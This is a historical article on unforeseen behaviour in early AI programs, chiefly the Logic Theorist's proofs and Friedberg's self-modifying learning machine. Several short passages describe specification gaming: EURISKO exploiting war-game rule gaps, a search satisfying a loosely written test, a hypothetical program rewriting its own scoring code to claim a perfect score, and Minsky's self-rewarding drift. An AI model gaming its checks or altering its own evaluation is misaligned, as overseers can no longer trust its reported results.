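# Unexpected behaviour in early self-modifying and general problem-solving AI programs

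## What it means for a program to surprise its maker

Between the mid-1950s and the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers wrote programs to solve many kinds of problems, such as proving theorems, playing board games, drawing up plans and proposing new mathematical ideas. Some of these programs were self-modifying, meaning that they changed their own stored results, weights, rules or code while running. Although the researchers had written every instruction in the starting code, several reported behaviour they had not foreseen. The Logic Theorist, which began proving theorems in logic in 1956, produced a shorter proof than the one in the treatise its theorems came from. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, won a war game with fleets that exploited gaps in the rules.

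Someone can write a whole program and still not know what it will do. A very small program is enough to show how this happens.

### A search by hand

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) posed the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The search space (the set of candidate solutions or steps a program could consider) is the 149 whole numbers from 51 to 199. A program that starts at 51 and tests each number in turn reaches the answer, 81, on its thirty-first trial (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81). Turing compared this method with picking numbers at random, which he thought was better when a problem has many solutions. His example has only one, so random picking would need 149 trials on average.

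A person would probably notice that the answer has to be a perfect square. Listing the squares in the range is a subproblem, one whose solution would help to solve the original problem. There are seven (64, 81, 100, 121, 144, 169 and 196), and the answer is 81.

With 149 candidates the saving hardly matters. It matters a great deal in games. In 1961 the American researcher Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, put a search of every path through checkers at some 10⁴⁰ move choices, and chess at 10¹²⁰, far beyond any computer that faster hardware could provide. Programs for such problems therefore rely on heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps to find a solution but does not guarantee one. (Minsky used the word more broadly, for any method that improves problem-solving, foolproof or not. The narrower sense is more useful for programs that went astray.)

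One heuristic for Turing's problem is to measure the gap between a number and the square of its digit sum, move to whichever neighbouring number has the smaller gap, and stop when neither neighbour is an improvement. The gap serves as an evaluation function, a formula or score by which a program judges positions, rules or ideas. Minsky called this kind of step-by-step improvement hill-climbing. The rule mostly fails, although it looks sensible. The gap is 15 at 51, 3 at 52 and 11 at 53, so a program that starts at 51 moves to 52 and stays there. One that starts at 60 gets stuck at 62. Only ten of the 149 possible starting points, the numbers from 79 to 88, lead to 81.

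Few people would guess that from reading the rule, even though it fits in one sentence and involves no randomness. The cause is easy to find afterwards by doing the arithmetic. Whenever the last digit rolls over from 9 to 0, the digit sum drops sharply and the gap jumps, so the numbers break up into short stretches that the program cannot cross.

*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs a series of radio talks from transcripts. In one of them, the mathematician Max Newman said the new computers were distinctive for "being able to do a big job from a few instructions", chiefly by repeating them, and he attributed the complexity of their behaviour to this. A programmer who has read the few instructions usually still has to run the program to learn how the big job comes out. Minsky similarly held that a computer does only what its programmer tells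 it to do "in a sense", since a programmer who has no solution can still tell the machine to look for one.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The argument over whether such results show a machine doing something other than what it was told is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage designed but never completed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that would be controlled by punched cards. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers in *Notes by the Translator*, a commentary attached to her translation of a memoir on it. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

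Lovelace was writing about where ideas come from. She did not claim that users would foresee every result, and other passages in the same notes suggest she knew they would not. She conceded that the cards might give the engine "wrong orders", even if the mechanism itself never erred. She also wrote that people might invent mathematical laws arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

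A century later, the physicist Douglas Hartree revived Lovelace's sentence. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces the dispute from Hartree's 1946 letter to the *Times*, which objected to the phrase "electronic brain", to his 1949 book, which quoted Lovelace in support. Turing's 1950 paper discussed the quotation under the heading "Lady Lovelace's Objection". Still, Hartree's book left open whether later machines might learn, and Turing wrote that he thoroughly agreed with him about that.

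Lovelace's wording changed as people repeated it. Jones found in the transcripts that by 1951 Hartree was telling radio listeners that "the machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform". Turing had already pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace did not write "only". Her second sentence describes how much the engine can do, and adding "only" turns it into a limit, though her remark about originating nothing already suggests one.

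Turing first replaced the objection with a version he found easier to test, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he did too little calculation to know what to expect, or did it carelessly, for instance by assuming that the voltage at one point would match the voltage at another. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The hill-climbing rule above is a fair counterexample.

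This is an inadequate reply to Lovelace. *Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018) argues that Turing was too quick and relied on an ambiguity in the word "surprise", and this seems right. A wrong guess about a voltage shows something about the person guessing, whereas Lovelace had denied that a machine could originate anything. Turing expected a critic to object that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. That may be so, but it doesn't settle whether the machine originated anything. A program can surprise its author without doing so, and whether it has done both has to be argued case by case.

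Turing's paper also describes a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took in a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next. The example shows how little an outsider can infer from behaviour alone, but not whether a program can surprise its author, since Turing had the text of the program and could in principle have worked out any reply. He also wrote that a person who trains a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims at a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

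### What a program can change in itself

Early computers with a single store held numbers and instructions there in the same form, so a program could modify itself by doing arithmetic on its instructions as easily as on its data. Jones quotes Hartree explaining on the radio that this was a routine technique, and warning listeners not to conclude that the machine was thinking for itself, because a programmer had worked out each alteration beforehand. His reason was true of the programs he had in mind, but it is less true when the alterations depend on what happens during a long run.

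A good deal then depends on which part of the program changes. The digit search can illustrate five levels.

| What changes | What the program does | Example in the digit search |
|---|---|---|
| Stored results | Keeps what it has found and uses it again | Saves the list of squares for the next problem |
| Numerical weights | Adjusts the numbers inside its evaluation function | Counts a small gap for less and a perfect square for more |
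| Rules | Adds, drops or rewrites "if this, then that" rules | Adds "if the number is not a square, skip it" |
| Instructions | Overwrites the elementary operations it consists of | Turns a step of 1 into a step of 10 |
| Scoring or control code | Alters the part that judges or directs all the rest | Accepts any gap below 5 as a solution |

The levels differ in how far an error can spread. A useless stored result wastes some memory and time, but a bad change to the scoring code affects how the program judges every later change, including any that might have corrected the error.

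Turing asked how the rules of a learning machine can change if they should completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are more limited and hold only for a time, while a fixed set of rules governs how they change. He compared this arrangement with the Constitution of the United States. The maker of a learning program wrote the fixed rules and knows them thoroughly, but the temporary rules depend on the program's history, and after a long run the maker may never have read them.

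The fixed part also has to determine which changes to make. A game of checkers ends in a win or a loss after a long series of choices, and the result alone does not show which choices produced it. Deciding which parts of a program to credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only if the decisions hardly depended on one another, and machines built that way were therefore weak at solving problems.

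Minsky also described a hypothetical failure in how a machine's results are scored. Suppose a trainer rewards a machine for good results, and a unit inside the machine learns which events usually come just before the reward and starts to issue rewards itself when they occur. The machine can then learn without its trainer. But if those learned signals can make further signals rewarding, the process reinforces itself, and Minsky warned that the machine's values might drift to a "nonadaptive" condition.

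### Kinds of surprise, and how to examine them

A definition of surprise helps separate the more interesting cases from mere carelessness. Ronald and Sipper's *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001) is about robots, but its account also applies to programs. Designers and observers describe a system in different languages. The designer describes its parts and their local interactions ("move to the neighbour with the smaller gap"), while the observer describes what it does ("gets stuck at 52"). Surprise arises when the observer knows the full design but still cannot easily see how it leads to the behaviour. The more work it takes to connect the two, the greater the surprise. The digit search stops being surprising after a few minutes of arithmetic. Ronald and Sipper thought that some evolved robots would keep surprising their builders even when they worked as intended, and likened building them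 to planning one's own surprise party.

Their definition covers surprises that otherwise have little in common, including unforeseen successes. If the digit search overwrites its step of 1 with a step of 10, it goes from 51 to 81 through only 61 and 71, and a programmer who had not worked this out beforehand would be pleased and puzzled. The Logic Theorist's short proof was also an unforeseen success.

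A change can also do the opposite of what its author predicted. A programmer might have the search record every number it tries, to avoid repeating work, and then find that checking the record takes longer than testing the number again.

In other cases the program meets its objective in a way the author did not intend. If the author wants 81 but loosely writes the test as "a gap of 3 or less", the program will report 52, which satisfies the test as written. Later researchers named this specification gaming, and EURISKO's fleets are an early and often cited example.

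Finally, a program may damage itself. A search that can rewrite its own scoring code might widen the margin of error it accepts until the first number it tries counts as a solution. It would then record a perfect score and never do anything useful again.

The boundaries between the four kinds depend partly on what the author wanted. Someone who needs only this one answer would call the lucky step of 10 a success, but someone who hoped for a method that works on other ranges would consider it close to a cheat. Hardware faults fall outside all four kinds, because a surprise worth studying comes from a program that ran as written. Turing separated "errors of functioning", where a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", where a machine in good order produces a false result.

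Four questions apply to every case. The first is what the maker expected. This is hard to establish because people seldom write their expectations down, and Turing admitted that he had usually forgotten his own assumptions by the time an experiment was over. A prediction printed before the run is much stronger evidence than one recalled afterwards. The second question is what the program did, in enough detail to distinguish the event from the way it was described. The third is how the program did it, traced through the rules and scores until the result no longer looks strange. The fourth is how we know. The evidence may be a paper with measurements from the time or an anecdote that the author told years later, but the best evidence is the code itself, which other people can run again.

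## The Logic Theorist: a shorter proof, and more knowledge that made it slower

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs of theorems in elementary logic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed it in 1955 and 1956 with the programmer Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation. They took its theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In January 1956 Simon told a class, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." No computer could run it yet. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) recounts that family members and students first acted out parts of the program by hand, and that RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC, produced proofs only in late 1956 and early 1957.

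The designers put some of their expectations in writing. By Shrager's account, Newell and Simon thought in mid-1956, based on the hand simulations, that the program would prove the sixty-odd theorems of the chapter. That October, Simon wrote to Russell that they wanted it to find proofs "similar to the proofs given there". *Problem-Solving*, Lewis's review of Simon's autobiography, quotes the letter. The program proved fewer theorems than they expected, but at least once it found a better proof than the one in the chapter.

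### How it searched for a proof

The theorems combine letters that stand for statements. ¬p means "not p", and p ∨ q means "p or q, or both". The formula p → q, "p implies q", is shorthand for ¬p ∨ q. The program began with five axioms, which are accepted without proof.

| Number | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (p ∨ p) → p | "p or p" amounts to p |
| 1.3 | q → (p ∨ q) | A true statement stays true with "p or" in front of it |
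| 1.4 | (p ∨ q) → (q ∨ p) | The two sides of an "or" can trade places |
| 1.5 | (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → (q ∨ (p ∨ r)) | So can the first two of three alternatives |
| 1.6 | (q → r) → ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) | An implication survives with "p or" in front of both sides |

The Logic Theorist had four methods, all of which worked backward from the goal toward stored formulas. Substitution replaced a letter with a formula, the same one wherever that letter occurred, and could also exchange → and ∨ using the definition of →. If this turned a stored formula into the goal, the proof was complete. Detachment looked for a stored formula A → B whose right side matched the goal B, then made A a subproblem. The two chaining methods handled goals of the form A → C. Forward chaining found a stored A → B and left B → C to prove, while backward chaining found a stored B → C and left A → B.

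Every method depends on a matching routine, which compares two formulas piece by piece, starting from the outermost ∨ or →, and finds the substitutions that would make them identical. Matching alone is enough to prove theorem 2.01, (p → ¬p) → ¬p. The proof starts from axiom 1.2, (A ∨ A) → A. Replacing A with ¬A gives (¬A ∨ ¬A) → ¬A. By definition, the left side is A → ¬A, so the formula becomes (A → ¬A) → ¬A. Replacing A with p gives the theorem.

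*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) describes the executive routine that decided the order in which the program tried its methods. The routine tried substitution first, with every stored formula in turn. If that failed, it went through the store again with detachment, then with forward chaining, then with backward chaining. Whenever one of these three methods produced a subproblem, the routine immediately tried to prove it by substitution and, if that failed, added it to a waiting list. After trying every method on the original goal, it took the next subproblem from the list and repeated the cycle. It stopped when it found a proof or ran out of time, memory or subproblems. Because it took subproblems in the order they arose, the program tended to try short lines of reasoning before long ones.

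Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the JOHNNIAC the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order, and the program kept each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38 and failed on the other 14, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and reported failure on 2.31 after 23 minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that the program could not prove theorem 2.13, one of the 14, and believed that it could not prove one of the others.

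The Logic Theorist modified itself only at the shallowest level, by storing the theorems it had proved. Its methods and executive routine stayed as Shaw had coded them.

### Theorem 2.85

The program's best-known success is its proof of theorem 2.85:

((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r))

The formula is easy to check by cases, as Pratt (2011) did in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. If p is true, both halves of the formula are true. If p is false, the formula reduces to (q → r) → (q → r). But Whitehead and Russell had set out to derive everything from the axioms, and the program had to do the same.

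Whitehead and Russell's own derivation is roundabout. It first shows that if p ∨ q implies some statement, then q alone implies it. Next it supposes ¬p, under which p ∨ r reduces to r, and argues that q → r follows. Finally it turns "if not p, then q → r" into "p, or q → r". In *The propositional logic of Principia Mathematica and some of its forerunners*, O'Leary used a computer program to expand *Principia*'s compressed proofs into full ones, but this one could not be expanded because a middle step cites a theorem, 2.83, that does not yield the line it needs. The derivation that the machine improved on therefore contained a mistake, though the theorem still holds, since the missing line is true and the rest of the proof works once it is added.

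The machine's proof is much harder to find than the story about it. Pratt asked the list whether anyone knew the actual argument. The program's methods do allow a very short one, whether or not it is the one the JOHNNIAC printed:

| Step | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q → (p ∨ q) | Axiom 1.3 |
| 2 | ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → (p ∨ r)) | Step 1 and theorem 2.06, by detachment |
| 3 | (q → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)) | Axiom 1.5, with q → r written as ¬q ∨ r |
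| 4 | ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)) | Steps 2 and 3, by chaining |

Theorem 2.06 is the rule that implications chain together: (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)). Working backward from the goal, the program would need three moves. Backward chaining with axiom 1.5 leaves step 2 to prove, detachment with 2.06 leaves step 1, and substitution matches step 1 to an axiom. Whitehead and Russell were one line away from this proof. Their opening step becomes step 2 when p ∨ r is substituted in the right place, and axiom 1.5 then completes the proof. Instead, they went on to consider the case of ¬p, as a person naturally might. The program could not take that detour because it had no method for splitting a problem into cases.

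The shorter proof of theorem 2.85 seems to have come from a separate machine run, some time before September 1957. Shrager counts it among the 38 successes, and History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* presents the two results together. It cannot have been one of the 38, because that test stopped at the fifty-second theorem and 2.85 comes almost at the end of a chapter of more than sixty. In a letter that September, Simon told Russell that the machine had created "a beautifully simple proof" to replace a far more complex one, and that it had needed less than five minutes. The published extract of the letter does not number the theorem, but the description fits 2.85, and Lewis also credits the JOHNNIAC with the proof.

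### Russell's letters and the journal's refusal

Simon wrote to Russell twice, and the two replies are easy to confuse. BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence at McMaster University, dates the first letter 2 October 1956 and lists the 1956 paper on the program as its enclosure. Russell answered on 2 November. According to BRACERS, he was ready to believe that "everything in deductive logic can be done by a machine". He also wished that he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand", as quoted in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991). He was joking about the program in general, as Simon did not tell him about the beautifully simple proof until ten months later.

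Simon sent his letter to Russell on 9 September 1957, according to BRACERS, together with the 1957 papers. Portal Site for Russellian in Japan's *プリンキピア・マテマティカ 対 コンピュータ* reprints part of the exchange from *Dear Bertrand Russell*, a 1969 collection of letters. Simon wondered whether schoolboys should hear of such things. Russell replied that he was "delighted by your example of the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me", and asked how anyone could expect boys to learn to do sums once they knew machines did them better.

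Shrager repeats the usual account that Russell responded with delight. Lewis reads a sardonic tone in the response and thinks Simon missed it. The remark about sums supports Lewis, because in it Russell treated the machine's proof as arithmetic.

Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a short article on the proof for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that they listed the program as a co-author. Pratt found two explanations for the rejection. The first is that the journal would not publish a proof co-authored by a computer program. He traced this to the Babbage Institute through a rare-book dealer's website, and also found it in a book on computational discovery. The second, from Wikipedia, is that the editor objected that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable, and apparently overlooked the unusual author. Wikipedia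 cited a history of AI by Daniel Crevier, but Pratt could not find the claim there. He asked for the editor's exact reason, and without the refusal itself neither explanation deserves much confidence. The second is quite plausible, though, since Pratt himself thought the theorem too trivial to interest professional logicians.

The Logic Theorist has also been wrongly credited with an elegant proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The proof compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with its own mirror image, ACB, and requires no extra lines. The sides AB and AC of the first match the sides AC and AB of the second, and the angle between them is the same, so the triangles are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C. The Logic Theorist did not handle geometry. Minsky found this proof while simulating a geometry program by hand, and a geometry program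 that Herbert Gelernter built later found it too. Pratt points out that Pappus already knew it in antiquity.

### More theorems, more work

Simon's letter of September 1957 also mentioned evidence that "the learned man and the wise man are not always the same person". Russell was pleased to have an exact demonstration that "wisdom is not the same thing as erudition". They were probably referring to a result in *Empirical explorations* that is better documented than the proof of 2.85 but has had far less attention.

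Newell, Shaw and Simon had the Logic Theorist prove theorem 2.48, ¬(p ∨ q) → (p ∨ ¬q), twice and counted the primitive operations, the elementary steps of its programming language. They had predicted that the proof would take fewer operations with more theorems in store. It took 51,450 with all the earlier theorems of the chapter, and 18,558 with only the axioms and one other theorem.

Their prediction was sensible, because a stored theorem can save the program from working out the same thing again. Theorem 2.48 shows how useful a stored theorem can be. Theorem 2.46 is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬q, and axiom 1.3 gives ¬q → (p ∨ ¬q), so chaining the two proves 2.48 in one step.

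But the executive routine could not identify these two formulas in advance. It tried each method on every stored formula, and each formula that fit produced a subproblem, which the routine then compared with the whole store. About forty formulas, including the axioms, come before 2.48. In the worst case, where every formula fits under detachment and both kinds of chaining, a store of 6 produces 18 subproblems and 108 further comparisons, while a store of 40 produces 120 subproblems and 4,800 comparisons. Most formulas do not fit most goals, so the full store, though every theorem in it was correct, slowed the program by a factor of about 2.8, far less than in the worst case.

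It is less clear how far this generalizes, because the figures concern one theorem. The small store's one extra theorem was also probably there because somebody knew it would be useful, and if so, that person had already done part of the search. The result shows that a store of correct results can hinder a program more than it helps when the program has no way to choose among them, but not that a program is better off ignorant. Researchers in the 1980s found that stored knowledge could slow learning programs in the same way, and they named this the utility problem.

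One remedy was a similarity test that rejected unpromising formulas before the time-consuming matching began. The test compared rough features of two formulas, such as how many letters and how many different letters each side had, and passed the pair to the matching routine only if the features agreed. For example, the left side of theorem 2.01, p → ¬p, has two letters, both the same. The left side of axiom 1.2 does too, so the pair passes. The left side of axiom 1.4 has two different letters, so the test rejects that axiom.

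The test was meant to save work, but it also added some, because the program had to work out the features of each formula before it could compare them. On theorem 2.45 the search took 26,739 operations with the test and 22,914 without it, an increase of about a sixth. Whether such a filter saves work overall depends on how many pairs it rejects and how much work matching them would have taken, and a programmer can hardly know either before running it.

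### Wang's objection

The logician Hao Wang thought the Logic Theorist used the wrong method. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for an IBM 704 that proved the same 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of it spent on reading in and printing out. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) reports that Theorem 2.45, which had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, took about 3 seconds, and that Theorem 2.31, on which it had failed after 23 minutes, took about 6 seconds. The Logic Theorist ran on a different machine, the JOHNNIAC, so these times are not an exact comparison of the methods. But the difference in hardware does not explain why the Logic Theorist failed on some theorems when Wang's program failed on none. Wang's program went on to prove all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia Mathematica*.

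His method takes a formula apart instead of searching for a way to build it. It works on lines with formulas on either side of an arrow, written ⇒ to distinguish it from → ("implies"). A line holds if at least one formula on the right is true whenever everything on the left is. For theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, the first line is ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p. A negated formula can move across the arrow if it drops its negation sign, so the line becomes ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q and then p ⇒ p ∨ q. An "or" on the right splits into its parts, which gives p ⇒ p, q. Since p is now on both sides, the line must hold, and so must the theorem.

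There is one such rule for each connective on each side of the arrow. Every step removes a connective, so the process always ends, producing a proof if the formula is a theorem and a counterexample if it is not. The process doesn't use earlier theorems, so the kind of added knowledge that slowed the Logic Theorist down on 2.48 would not affect it.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by comparing them with an automatic proof procedure that would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that it was hardly just to prove the worth of heuristics against "a particularly inefficient algorithm". He compared his own approach with theirs, though he conceded that people would call this unfair because the two were so different. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that the three had "failed even to kill the chicken".

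The usual answer to Wang's timings is that Newell and Simon had a different goal. According to Pratt, Wang asked how a person or a machine might find proofs by algorithm and was free to choose a convenient system, while Newell and Simon asked how people solve the problems that Whitehead and Russell had set themselves, which tied them to the same axioms. Simon's first letter to Russell supports this, describing the work as simulating "certain human problem-solving processes". On this view, what matters is whether people search as the program did, and Wang's timings have no bearing on that.

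This answers only part of the criticism. If the Logic Theorist is a model of human reasoning, its slowness does not count against it, and being slowed by what it had learned might even count in its favour. But the argument about thousands of years was about efficiency, and Wang was right about that. Wang was also disappointed by another of his own programs, which made up propositions and was supposed to pick out the interesting theorems. In an hour it tested about 14,000 propositions and kept about 1,000, far too many, because its rules for recognizing trivial theorems were too crude.

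### Running the program again

By March 2026, Shrager had the old program working again. He had no copy of the JOHNNIAC code, so he used a listing in Stefferud (1963), *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND memorandum containing a version of the program rewritten for teaching. That version was in IPL-V, a later version of the program's original language. Shrager and his helpers transcribed the listing, and he wrote an interpreter to run it on a modern computer. The restored program proved 16 of 23 theorems, within a limit of 20,000 machine cycles for each. The whole run takes a few seconds.

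Shrager's account of the work bears on every claim of surprising behaviour in this kind of program. At first the errors caused crashes, which he could trace. Later the program ran without crashing but missed easy theorems, fell into runaway recursions and failed to detect when it had found a proof. A heuristic search is supposed to try dead ends and back out of them, so Shrager could not tell whether the program had backed out correctly or because of a bug. Shaw had described the same problem to the historian Pamela McCorduck. Late in development, the program's behaviour looked reasonable on the surface, but its makers could not tell whether a result came from the heuristics or from an error.

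The language models Gemini, from Google, and Claude, from Anthropic, helped Shrager by reading thousands of lines of execution records. The last bug was in an operation that copies lists, and changing one line fixed it. Shrager's version had matched the 1964 manual but not the original, on a deck of punched cards from 1962.

Shaw's difficulty raises a doubt about the operation count for 2.48 that doesn't apply to the proof of 2.85. Anyone can check a proof line by line, however the program found it, but a count of operations is only as trustworthy as the program that produced it. An unnoticed bug could have inflated the figure of 51,450 without making any proof invalid. Shrager's 23 theorems include neither 2.48 nor 2.85, so his run doesn't test either result.

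The restored version proves 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, which the program could not prove in 1957, probably because Stefferud had added a method for replacing one part of a formula. By the time the program reaches 2.13, it has proved p ∨ ¬p (2.11) and p → ¬¬p (2.12). Substituting ¬p for p in 2.12 gives ¬p → ¬¬¬p, which allows the program to replace the ¬p in 2.11 with ¬¬¬p and so obtain 2.13. The original methods worked on whole formulas and could not make this replacement. If they applied detachment with axiom 1.4, they got the subproblem ¬¬p → p, which is theorem 2.14, and *Principia* derives 2.14 from 2.13.

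The restored program then fails on 2.14, although a single use of axiom 1.4 would derive it from 2.13. The cause could be a limit of Stefferud's code or a remaining fault in the interpreter, and the list of results isn't enough to tell which. Shrager calls the 16 successes consistent with the original's known behaviour. That is fair, but the comparison is limited because the code is a revision with at least one new ability.

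David Moews has since worked on an even earlier version, which Newell and Simon (1956) described in *The Logic Theory Machine*. No computer of the time ran it, but Simon's students carried it out by hand. In 2026, Moews wrote an interpreter for its instructions and got them to work. The program is little more than 400 lines long, compared with nearly 3,000 in the 1963 listing, because people acting out a program can fill in many details that a computer needs spelled out.

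## Friedberg's learning machine: rewriting instructions did worse than chance

The Logic Theorist added theorems to its store but never altered its own instructions. In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student working at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, tried to get a computer to write its instructions by trial and error. The machine learned some very simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as choosing programs at random would have.

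Friedberg published the first results in January 1958, in *A Learning Machine: Part I*. He was interested in tasks that nobody could write a method for, such as translating languages or directing an organization. The textbook *Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues, 1998) quotes his reasoning. People who cannot describe how to do a task can often still tell whether someone has done it, so a machine might "gravitate toward those procedures which most often elicit from us a favorable response". Friedberg added that such a machine "would still have to be told precisely how to learn". His idea is close to Turing's picture of a learning machine.

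### Herman, the Teacher and the Learner

Friedberg simulated all three parts of his system on an IBM 704. Herman was an imaginary computer, the Teacher tested its answers, and the Learner changed Herman's program.

Herman's program had 64 instructions and worked on 64 bits of data. As Banzhaf and colleagues describe it, each instruction had an operation code, which specified the kind of action, and two operands, which specified the data bits or instructions it applied to. An instruction could change any bit or jump to any other instruction. If each operand can point to any of 64 places, each operation code has 4,096 possible pairs of operands. There would then be more than 10²³¹ possible programs, far more than Minsky's figure for chess.

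One task was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and put the result in an assigned location. The Teacher reported only success or failure, not which instruction was at fault.

The Learner had to use these reports to improve its programs, which is a very pure form of the credit assignment problem. Friedberg's principle was to choose, for each location, the candidate instruction most often associated with success. Whenever a program succeeded, each of its instructions received credit in its own location, which made it more likely to appear there in later programs. Another instruction could replace one with a poor record, and random changes supplied new candidates. The Learner's own rules for making these changes stayed fixed.

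### One cycle in miniature

A toy version with programs of only two instructions shows how the principle works and how it can go wrong. The task is again AND. The answer bit starts at 0, and the Learner has two candidate instructions for each location, which makes four possible programs. The last column counts how many of the four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) each program gets right.

| First instruction | Second instruction | Right answers |
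|---|---|---|
| Stop if the first bit is 0 | Copy the second bit into the answer | 4 |
| Stop if the first bit is 0 | Leave the answer at 0 | 3 |
| Stop if the first bit is 1 | Copy the second bit into the answer | 2 |
| Stop if the first bit is 1 | Leave the answer at 0 | 3 |

Suppose the third program is in place and the Teacher supplies the input 01. The first bit is 0, so the program does not stop, and the second instruction copies a 1 into the answer. The right answer is 0, so the Teacher reports a failure and neither instruction earns any credit.

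The Learner then reviews the second location. With the current first instruction, copying the second bit has succeeded half the time, while leaving the answer at 0 has succeeded three times in four, so the Learner replaces the copying instruction. This raises the program's score, but the fault was in the first instruction, and the Learner has removed the one required for the correct program.

The new program always answers 0. When it fails on 11, the Learner may turn to the first location, but both candidates there score three out of four, so its records don't favour either. To reach the correct program, it must choose the right first instruction by luck and then try copying again while that instruction is still there. Averaging the scores over both partners would not help much. Copying scores 4 with one partner and 2 with the other, while leaving the answer alone scores 3 with each, so both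 total six out of eight.

### Several hundred thousand errors

Herman had 64 locations instead of two. *Some experiments in machine learning*, a March 1959 conference paper, reports that Friedberg's method made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial on one of the simplest tasks he could imagine. (A one-bit answer is often right by luck, so a "successful trial" presumably means more than a single correct answer.) Minsky estimated that the machine took about 1,000 times as long to learn as would be expected from pure chance.

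If the two figures refer to similar tasks, a purely random search would have needed to try only hundreds of the 10²³¹ possible programs. So few would be enough because a very simple task has an enormous number of solutions, since most of the 64 instructions can be almost anything as long as they do not interfere with the answer. Turing had thought that random search was the better method for this kind of problem.

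*Some experiments in machine learning* argues from probability that a task that combined two such simple ones would take several hundred thousand times as long as either, perhaps a million hours of computer time, because a blind search has to get both halves right at once. If each half takes 300,000 tries, the pair takes 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion. A search that could finish one half and keep it before starting the other would need 600,000.

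The press reported the experiment more favourably. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported in January 1958 that the computer had been found to learn from experience. Friedberg was more careful, telling the paper that the machine had succeeded on its problems, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about". He compared his progress toward the ultimate goals of the research to the progress toward radio made by the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb.

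Friedberg had probably not expected an easy success. Minsky praised the first paper's introduction for its thoughtful discussion of whether the scheme was plausible, and wrote of doubts raised there. Still, the scores were meant to shorten the search, and the scored search took 1,000 times as long as an unscored one. The evidence is good by the standards of the period. The machine's makers published their experiments within two years, and Minsky's dispute with them was over what the results meant.

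### What the second paper changed

In the second part of *A Learning Machine* (July 1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to improve the machine by changing how it generated programs and how it rewarded instructions. They also tried "priming", or starting the machine with some useful instructions already in place. By Minsky's account, these changes improved the machine to only a little worse than chance.

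For comparison, Friedberg and colleagues ran machines without the scoring mechanism. The machines that kept scores generally did better, and the researchers concluded that grading individual instructions could help a machine learn.

A related study in the same paper treated the automatic debugging of programs as a special case of search. Partitioning a problem and dealing with the parts in order of difficulty helped. Minsky called this "some real success" and pointed out that the demonstration used no reinforcement. The arithmetic for the two-part task suggests why it worked. Solving the parts in sequence replaces a multiplication with an addition, with or without scoring.

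### Minsky's diagnosis

Minsky gave two reasons for the failure. One was what he called the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. In many difficult problems, a small change to a candidate solution affects its performance either not at all or by a very large amount. The search space is then mostly flat, and a hill-climbing program wanders across it without any sign of which direction leads up. The digit search had a different problem, because the gap changed at every step and led the program into a trap. It would have been on a mesa if the program had learned only whether each number was right or wrong, since 80 would then have looked no better than 52.

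The other reason was that the machine gave credit to single instructions. The value of an instruction that copies a bit depends on what the instructions around it do. Minsky argued that credit for a working program could go only to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines (blocks of code that do one job and can be called from other parts of a program). Because these groups are built out of smaller ones, he did not expect rewarding single instructions to work well.

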